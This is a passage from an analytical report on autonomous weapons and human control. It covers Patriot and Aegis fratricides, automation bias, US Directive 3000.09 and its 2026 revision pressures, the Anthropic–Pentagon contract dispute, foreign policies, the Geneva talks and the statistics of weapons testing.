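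Investigators disagreed with Hawley about blame. US Central Command found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that the public summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. If soldiers broke sound rules, the Army already had adequate control and needed to enforce it, but if Hawley is right, that control existed mostly in the written rules and not in practice. The summary took more than 20 months to appear, according to a report by the journalist Thomas Ricks in the AI Incident Database, and it has too little detail to settle the question.

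### One in a million, or two in eleven

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defence, reviewed the Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights over a month while some 60 Patriot batteries were operating. The panel estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million observations, the two shootdowns amount to one error per million.

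Hawley instead counts friendly aircraft as a share of the Patriot's engagements, which gives two out of 11, or 18 per cent. Both calculations are correct. The results differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. A seeker in a crowded sea has the same base-rate problem. The Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft in about 20,500 flights. That rate would have had to fall to about one in 450,000 for the Patriot to hit only one friendly aircraft for every hundred enemy missiles it engaged.

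The panel thought the Patriot's missile defence had been "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and the panel judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. It criticised the encrypted identification system, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war but had not been fixed.

### Supervision that turns into approval

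Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. Hawley calls it "automation misuse" and reports that investigators identified it as a major contributor to the 2003 shootdowns.

Operators are most likely to stop checking a system that is usually right. A crew that checks the computer a thousand times and finds no mistake learns that checking is a waste of effort. The crew also has little to do most of the time. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, the crew must work out what is happening, decide whether the computer is right, and act. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

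The chance of a wrong shot is roughly p × (1 − r), where p is the chance that the computer proposes a wrong target and r is the chance that the operator rejects it. If p is 1 in 1,000 and the operator rejects nine in ten wrong targets, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000. If the operator approves everything, r is zero and the risk stays at 1 in 1,000, but the military can still describe the weapon as under human control. Hawley complains that officials had long thought they could meet their requirement for "positive human control" with little more than having someone at the console.

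Missing information can lower r, as bias does. On the night the Tornado was shot down, the crew operating the missile system had almost no information that could contradict the computer. Even a thoroughly sceptical crew with the same missing codes, poor communications and one minute to decide might have fired. More training would do little for such a crew without a better picture of the airspace, and that picture would be of little use unless the crew looked at it. The British board listed both training and missing information as contributory factors without ranking them. Experiments on automation bias are useful because investigators cannot rerun the night with a different crew.

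### Restricted, retrained and kept

After White's death, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get permission, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

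The Defense Science Board wanted a longer-term change, with new software, displays and training that would give operators more control. The Army added oversight to decisions to fire and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reports that crews continued to make the same kinds of mistake in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

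The Army never gave up the Patriot. The board expected it to remain the main American air and missile defence well into the future, and CSIS's *Patriot* still describes it as the Army's primary system and reports that 18 countries operate it.

The restriction is good evidence that operator control matters to militaries. The batteries were already paid for and in place, so cost cannot explain it, and the timing strongly suggests that the shootdowns prompted it. It is weaker evidence of how much control matters, because by April 2003 Iraq had few missiles left to fire and the Air Force was giving up little. The restriction also protected the Air Force's own pilots, while soldiers on the ground would have borne most of the risk from a missile that nobody had permission to intercept.

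### The Vincennes and the case against human judgement

Some people object that human error is at least as bad as machine error, so keeping an operator in charge makes nobody safer. Their best example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 during a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined a powerful radar with computers for tracking targets and directing missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recordings with what the crew had reported.

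| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude around the time of launch | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Only a code of the type civilian aircraft use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The first mistake probably came from an identification set that the operator had to adjust by hand. He had pointed it at the airfield the airliner left from, and it did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so it may have picked up a military aircraft near the airfield. After he announced an F-14, another crewman began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own display must have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort new evidence to fit the story they already believe.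 The officer in charge of air defence passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. Captain Will Rogers, who was busy with the boats, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from the ship's computers. The crew wrongly trusted one another over the computers, which is the reverse of automation bias.

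An automatic Aegis might also have shot down the airliner. The system could track an aircraft but not identify its type. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude error was decisive, because the aircraft had left a partly military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings. If he was right, a computer programmed with the same warning signs could have fired too. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the error might have been pivotal. Display design also contributed, since the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time.

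The crew of the nearby frigate USS Sides also watched the aircraft, and their captain judged it no threat, partly because it was not on course to pass close to the ship. The Sides did not have Aegis and was not under the same pressure, so this is not a fair test of the two crews. It still shows that people watching the same aircraft can reach different conclusions, whereas identical software given the same data would reach the same one.

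Human error also killed people on the coalition's own side in 2003. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) describes how an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah on 23 March. Two days later, a British tank fired on another outside Basra and killed two soldiers, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*. In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have hit all three. If so, people can repeat a mistake in quick succession, much as a faulty machine can.

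These findings don't establish whether operators or computers make more mistakes, because inquiries do not count how many chances each had to attack the wrong target. The objection does show that an operator is no guarantee of safety, but it doesn't justify removing the operator, since both Patriot shootdowns began with a computer error.

Many accidents combine the two kinds of error so closely that assigning them to one or the other makes little sense. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also has Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. According to the Navy investigation recounted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew mistook the jets for Houthi cruise missiles and did not know that the ship's identification system was malfunctioning. They had also spent only seven of the previous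 45 days working with the rest of the carrier's group. The investigators blamed the captain for a decision that was "neither responsible nor prudent". But the Navy also found the identification problem on other ships, so replacing the captain would not have fixed it. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha. The gun, a 35-millimetre Oerlikon, had two barrels and computerised controls. Early coverage, including the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), described an officer trying to stop the gun as it swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells. ITWeb reported that the military was investigating a possible software fault, and the accident soon became a common example of a robot killing soldiers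 on its own side.

*Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports the defence minister's account to parliament. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart and facing north. One that technicians had just repaired swung 90 degrees to the left, so that it pointed along the line, and fired for an eighth of a second. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) instead gives eight shells in two seconds. By either figure, the burst ended before anyone could have reached a switch.

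In January 2008 a military board and the police both blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between a lever and the gearbox that turned the gun. The minister said that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Jim O'Halloran of Jane's, a defence publisher, had doubted the software theory from the start. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) reports that he suspected a jammed shell and said it was "not a robot gone out of control".

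Richard Young, who ran a South African defence technology company, disputed the finding that nobody had been negligent. Engelbrecht reports that Young believed the gun lacked its end-stops, physical barriers that would have kept it from turning outside a safe arc and cut its power if it began to. His criticism is compatible with the broken part, which explains why the gun swung, while missing end-stops would explain why nothing stopped it.

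A later inspection strengthens the mechanical explanation. According to Army Technology, 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type had broken spring pins. That is a failure rate of about one gun in five, which an inquiry into a single accident could not have established. The army bought spare parts and kept the guns.

No evidence suggests that the gun's computer selected the soldiers as targets, so little can be learned about autonomous targeting from Lohatlha. The accident is more useful as a case about control, because the burst was too short for even an alert supervisor to intervene. Only a limit fitted beforehand could have worked, such as end-stops on the gun, which serve the same purpose as the depth limit on the Mark 24 torpedo.

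### What militaries will put up with

South Africa could keep its guns because it could replace the pins. The problems with the Patriot and Aegis were much harder to fix, but the United States kept both systems because it had no better defence against fast missiles. After the Vincennes incident, Crowe strongly supported keeping an Aegis cruiser in the Gulf because Aegis was the best defence against Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which could reach a ship within seconds of launch. Even Hawley, who spent decades criticising how the Army used the Patriot's automatic mode, thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. American policy exempts defensive systems of this kind.

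Militaries also reacted differently depending on who died. After the Patriot killed three allied airmen, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire. After the Vincennes killed 290 civilians, the Navy kept the same type of ship in the same waters, and Crowe recommended better displays. These reactions are only weak evidence that militaries want control mainly to protect their own side, because the cases differed in other ways. Aegis had recorded the airliner's flight correctly, so restricting it would not have addressed the cause. The Navy also still faced the Silkworms, while the threat from Iraqi missiles was almost over when the Air Force restricted the Patriot.

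## What official rules require before an autonomous weapon is fielded

The U.S. rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The Patriot and Aegis are allowed to fire automatically because the directive makes an exception for defending crewed ships and bases. For most other autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve the design before full development begins, and three must approve the finished weapon before troops receive it.

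The directive sets requirements for weapons but prohibits none, according to Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy when the new version came out. He told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

### What the directive requires of a weapon

The central requirement of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each target. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends a munition to search an uninhabited stretch of desert for half an hour might therefore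 meet the requirement without seeing the targets.

The Department of Defense also requires testing that gives officials "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. This demand for predictability is hard to meet because testers cannot try tactics the enemy has not yet devised. If a munition recognises vehicles partly by their hot engines, for example, an enemy who learns this can mislead it by lighting fires beside a bus depot. The department therefore requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, and proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly when it does something unintended.

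A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. These limits reduce the number of wrong targets the weapon can encounter, as short battery life did for the Mark 24 torpedo.

Jamming removes one of these two options, because a munition without a datalink cannot request operator input. But the munition may still keep searching and attacking as long as it can stay within its limits, unless the commander has required a working link. The directive thus treats predictability and operator control as partial substitutes.

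The weapon's controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. They must show the system's status and which actions the operator and the system each perform, and they must come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Patriot launchers' "ready" setting, which surprised the officer who used it in 2003, failed this standard in practice.

A procedure for switching off a function may not provide a way to recall a munition in flight. The requirement is stricter for weapons that use AI because the directive incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A radar-hunting munition with a simple library of signals and no datalink might satisfy the directive's wording, but a similar munition with an AI camera would have more difficulty.

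Finally, the weapon must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. The department defines "minimise" loosely, as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It explicitly does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a force could achieve by never firing. This resembles the theoretical comparison of gain and loss. The directive doesn't quantify "acceptable", so a munition that struck one neutral ship for every seven hostile ones could pass or fail depending on who reviewed it and what was at stake.

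The 2023 version differs from the 2012 one in several details that bear on control.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | To give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed vehicles, ships and bases, if they do not select people as targets | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels; equipment only as targets |
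| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that loses its link | Must not select new targets by itself | No separate rule |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

Dropping the rule about lost links may loosen the requirements only slightly in practice. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and under the 2023 text any weapon with such a mode needs senior approval unless another exemption applies. The change to the waiver may also have little effect. The new text no longer protects the legal review from a waiver, but a separate passage, which the waiver clause does not cover, still requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the department buys or modifies.

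### Two approvals, several exemptions and a waiver

The first approval comes before formal development, when a programme moves from trying out technology to engineering a weapon for production. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They verify that the design allows for human judgment, keeps to limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review.

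The second approval comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. Plans were enough for the first approval, but the officials must now verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that training has prepared operators to understand what it can and cannot do.

An approval covers a particular weapon and a particular use. If a service substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings, or expects different countermeasures, it must go through both rounds of approval again.

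Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and controls. The exemption from review also covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle one by one, and weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The defensive category includes the Patriot's automatic mode, so the department has exempted one of the few kinds of autonomous weapon known to have killed friendly forces, provided an operator supervises it.

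The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, cyber weapons, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance with a laser. Excluding hand-guided munitions is reasonable because a person steers them, but excluding mines is harder to reconcile with a concern for predictability. Other American policies restrict mines, but the directive is evidently not a general rule against unpredictable weapons.

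When the military need is urgent, any of the senior reviewers may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for the waiver or require a later review. The waiver applies only to the two approvals and their checklists, so the sections on testing and human judgment remain in force. A service using a waiver would still have to test its weapon properly, but the senior officials would not have to verify that it had done so.

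### An imagined munition on the approval chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Suppose the US Army proposes a loitering munition to hunt mobile air-defence launchers. It searches a square 10 kilometres on each side for up to 40 minutes, recognises launchers with an AI camera, and dives on the first one it finds. An operator can watch and abort the attack, but if the enemy jams the datalink, the munition continues without the operator.

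| Question on the chart | Answer for this munition |
|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | No. It is new and selects its own targets. |
| Is it a supervised weapon defending crewed platforms or bases against sudden or massed attack? | No. It goes looking for targets. |
| Is it a supervised weapon defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels? | No. |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | No. It carries an explosive warhead. |

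Because all four answers are no, the munition goes to the senior reviewers, who would probably ask at the first review what it does under jamming. Suppose it navigates by satellite and, when the enemy jams that signal too, its estimate of its own position drifts by up to 100 metres a minute. After 20 minutes the estimate could be off by 2 kilometres, so the munition could be over a village outside the square while its computer shows it just inside.

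The Army could meet the requirement by shrinking the search area as the error grows. After t minutes without satellite signals, the munition must stay at least 0.1t kilometres inside each edge of the square, so it can search a square with sides of 10 − 0.2t kilometres. The search area falls from 100 square kilometres to 36 after 20 minutes and to 4 after 40. The munition stays predictable but loses most of its search area in the conditions that made the Army want an autonomous mode.

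At the second review, the officials would examine the munition's test results. If the camera had mistaken fuel tankers for launchers, engineers would have to show that they could correct the software fast enough for the fix to be useful.

The Army could avoid both reviews by making an operator choose every target. The software could still find and rank the launchers, but the munition would be useless whenever jamming cut its link to the operator. Commanders could not restore the autonomous mode in the field without approval, because the directive forbids them to modify or use an exempt weapon in ways that would end its exemption unless they get approval first.

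An easier route depends on how the Army describes the mission. If a reconnaissance aircraft spots a battery of four launchers and an operator sends the munition after it, the operator has arguably selected a specific target group. That would make the weapon semi-autonomous, even though its software decides which launcher to hit. The same munition would be autonomous if it were sent to search the same area for any launcher. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt, but they have an incentive to treat doubtful cases as exempt.

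### Orders to move faster

Pressure on these rules increased on 9 January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department in an AI strategy memo to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what its designers and users intend, so a poorly aligned weapon may do something its operators do not want. The memo covered all military AI, from office software to drone swarms. In it, Hegseth also promised to remove obstacles to fielding, among which he counted testing and certification, and gave a team of officials power to waive requirements that Congress had not written into law, which include Directive 3000.09.

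Hegseth's sentence is an official version of the argument that competition rewards risk. He ranks the harm from delay above the possible harm from misbehaviour, for AI in general and before anyone has tested a particular system. An official who applied this ranking strictly to the imagined munition would field it with the drift problem unsolved. But the memo left the directive in force, so a service still needed both approvals or a waiver to field the munition.

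President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that their AI is reliable and controllable. It gives the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year after that. It also orders standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days. Better methods could make testing both quicker and more informative, so that speed and control would not conflict. The White House has not said which takes priority when they do.

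Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the memorandum as a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails, but its instructions for updating the weapons directive are brief. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and be consistent with the rest of the memorandum. Officials could meet both requirements by shortening the reviews, or by keeping them and adding new rules for AI.

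In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after such an incident. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to cause one by feeding false signals to a weapon that the department had fielded in a hurry. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was responsible for limiting harm to civilians.

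This argument for predictability is based on military self-interest, and it goes beyond the usual concern about battlefield losses. If a wrong strike on an ally's bus can close an air base, the harm is far larger than the direct damage, which is all that a simple comparison of gain and loss includes. Deliberate deception also makes such a strike more likely. The letter offers no evidence that any adversary has planned such an operation, though Gallego asked whether the department had looked into it.

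The 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. As of early December, no revised text appears to be public, nor does any announcement that the department had finished the update or missed the deadline. The January 2023 version therefore remains the latest one available. A 2023 law requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members may learn of a revision before the public does. Meanwhile, the department is going ahead with plans for more autonomous weapons, and aims to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

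### What Congress proposed

The directive is only department policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it, while a law would be harder to undo. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would make the existing review process law while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

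The draft would also be stricter than the directive about operator control. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. Read literally, these conditions would make it difficult to field a munition without a datalink, such as the Harpy. The directive allows tight limits on time and area to make up for the lack of a link, but the draft might not.

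The committee also proposed a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Accident inquiries lack evidence about how often supervision works, and the record would provide some of it if units reported honestly. Honest reporting is doubtful, though, if commanders think a report might lead to restrictions on a weapon they want to keep.

Most of the text came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also incorporates much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). It would forbid any use of AI or autonomy in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten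 Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill. A committee draft has no legal force until both houses pass it and the president signs it, but support from both parties suggests that requiring operator control was not an especially partisan idea.

### Anthropic and the question of who decides

A supplier can also refuse to let a military use a product it considers unreliable. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. It barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January memo required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

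Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "not reliable enough" to run weapons that take humans out of the decision entirely, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. But he thought fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the department on making the technology more reliable.

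The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using Claude for autonomous weapons without human involvement, and that the law and its own policies already governed such weapons. In its view, a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. A commander who builds a plan around an AI system also needs to know that its supplier will not withdraw it halfway through, so the department could argue that the company's restrictions were themselves a source of unpredictability.

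Neither side gave way. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses to keep out suppliers it suspects of sabotage or foreign influence. The Arms Control Association calls the department's actions "unprecedented". Within hours, OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while that case went on.

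In June, while the legal dispute was still unresolved, the White House made the department's position general policy. NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though exceptions can last up to a year. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or modify it without the government's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that observers largely saw the contract rule as a response to Anthropic. The courts have yet to make a final decision about Anthropic's treatment, but the department did not adopt its restrictions as rules.

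The two sides were arguing about who should judge reliability, so their dispute doesn't show that militaries are indifferent to it, even though the supplier raised the concern and the customer punished the supplier for doing so. The department never said that it would field a weapon it considered unreliable, and no public evidence shows that it had put Claude in charge of selecting and attacking targets. Its refusal to write the restriction into a contract is at most weak evidence that it wanted to keep that option open. Anthropic also had reasons besides reliability for wanting the restriction, including its reputation with customers and employees.

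### Other countries' rules

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers all military AI, from logistics software to weapons, and requires teams to manage safety, ethical and legal risks from the first design until the system leaves service. Riskier projects need approval at a higher level. The rulebook's principles include reliability and sufficient human understanding of how a system works. For weapons, British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets.

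"Context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American "appropriate". The two policies differ more in which weapons they cover. The American review requirement depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, whatever the technology, while JSP 936 applies to systems that use AI. Brimstone's original radar mode compares what it detects with a stored library, which raises an obvious question about who selects the target, but it is much less clear that such software counts as AI.

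NATO adopted six principles for the military use of AI in 2021, two of which closely match the American ones. Reliability means that an AI system has well-defined uses and that its users test it for those uses throughout its life. Governability includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO leaves its members to apply the principles and cannot stop a member from fielding a weapon that breaks them. The principles show what allied governments can agree to say, but they are weaker evidence of which weapons their armed forces will refuse to buy.

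China has told UN meetings that it favours banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its 2022 working paper describes them by five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that nobody can stop is completely outside operator control, and one that learns in ways that exceed human expectations is extremely unpredictable. China considers a weapon acceptable if it stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time.

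Under China's proposal, a weapon apparently must have all five features to be unacceptable, and probably no existing weapon does. China's Harpy cannot be recalled, but it attacks only known types of radar and does not learn, so the proposed ban would not cover it. It does not meet China's description of an acceptable weapon either. Many real weapons are likewise neither banned nor acceptable under the proposal, and China could support it without giving up any of them.

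Russia has opposed a new treaty and argues that existing law is sufficient. It accepts that people should remain in control of autonomous weapons, but insists that each state should choose how. Its papers for the UN talks list direct control by an operator as only one method, alongside others such as making the weapon more reliable and limiting its targets, operating time and area. This position is close to the American directive, which also accepts limits set before launch. The main difference is that Russia has published no comparable procedure, with named officials and checklists, for deciding whether a weapon meets the standard. Russia officially accepted the Uran-9 within months of the report on the vehicle's control failures in Syria.

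### The decision in Geneva

International talks have taken place mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers and restricts some uses of mines. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

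The drafters must first agree on what they are regulating. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The American definition would cover the Harpy and the Patriot in automatic mode, which many armed forces already own, while the Chinese definition might cover nothing in service. States that want a strong agreement must therefore choose between a broad definition, which gives military powers more to lose by signing, and a narrow one, under which those powers would give up little.

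The decision does not yet restrict any weapon. If a binding agreement follows, it will make militaries' motives harder to determine, as the mine treaty did.

### Whether the conditions bind

Written conditions are evidence of what officials believe a responsible military should require, or of what they want others to think they require. The 2023 directive is fairly strong evidence of what officials believe, because it is too detailed to be merely a public statement. It covers, for instance, what a munition should do when it cannot finish an attack inside its assigned area. But a rule affects adoption only if it changes what a military does, for example if officials refuse a weapon that a service wants, send it back for redesign, or restrict where commanders may use it.

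No such decision under the directive appears to be public. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials have repeatedly declined to discuss whether particular weapons have gone through the review. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that the department had said little about how it applies the directive. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published refusal to approve a weapon could reveal to an enemy how to defeat it.

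The lack of known refusals could have several explanations. The review may be so demanding that services do not propose weapons they expect to fail, in which case the rule would restrain them without leaving a record. The review may approve every weapon. Or services may avoid it by keeping a person in the decision, in which case the directive would encourage operator control mainly by making the alternative inconvenient. The imagined munition would then reach troops sooner in its semi-autonomous version, and an outsider might conclude that the Army had judged the autonomous mode too unpredictable when it had only wanted to avoid two rounds of review.

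Waivers are easier to interpret than approvals, because a waiver means that someone wanted the weapon before it had met the conditions. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records an enacted provision on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive, which makes them harder to hide. A waiver for a weapon with unresolved faults would count strongly against the claim that predictability and control are necessary. If years of urgent demand from commanders produced no waivers, that would support the claim, provided that the services were not avoiding the review by calling their weapons semi-autonomous.

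Enforcement also depends on having enough people to check the weapons. The Senate committee wanted the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive enemies. The Arms Control Association points out that the department's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two thirds. An official who must certify "sufficient confidence" with a third of the money can delay weapons, test fewer of them properly, or accept less evidence for each.

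## What tests can and cannot establish

Militaries use test and evaluation, which consists of trials and analysis, to judge whether a weapon works and is safe to field. If they adopt only weapons whose behaviour they can foresee, tests ought to provide much of that foresight. A few trials can expose a bad weapon, but it takes thousands to show that a weapon almost never attacks the wrong target.

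### From the simulator to the fleet

Testing usually starts with simulation. Engineers run the weapon's software on artificial radar or camera data, so they can test thousands of attacks without losing a missile. They then fly real prototypes in developmental trials and fix the faults they find. They often carry a seeker under an aircraft past real ships or vehicles and record what it would have attacked.

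In operational trials, ordinary crews use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as safety allows. These trials matter most for operator control, because the engineers who built a console will handle it better than a tired crew. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, in 1983 to oversee them. In a letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) attributes the decision to scandals over poor testing, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York's test failures.

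Testing continues after a weapon enters service. The US Navy kept test-launching the land-attack Block IV Tomahawk from 2004 to 2013. By 2008 these flights had revealed a design problem that could have made the missile less reliable, and DOT&E reported that the Navy had corrected it. In 2012 a missile ended its own flight after an engine flame-out. Early trials can easily miss rare faults like these.

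### What a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon has a chance p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The approximation is good once n reaches a few dozen.

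| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, it takes about 4,700.

Even an impressive test record can leave a lot of uncertainty. In the 2005 Brimstone trials, 30 of 31 missiles hit, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. Those trials also provide little evidence about discrimination unless the range held buses and friendly vehicles that the missile could have hit by mistake. A missile that flies over an empty range towards a lone target cannot attack the wrong one, so a thousand perfect flights of that kind would leave the risk of an unintended engagement almost unknown.

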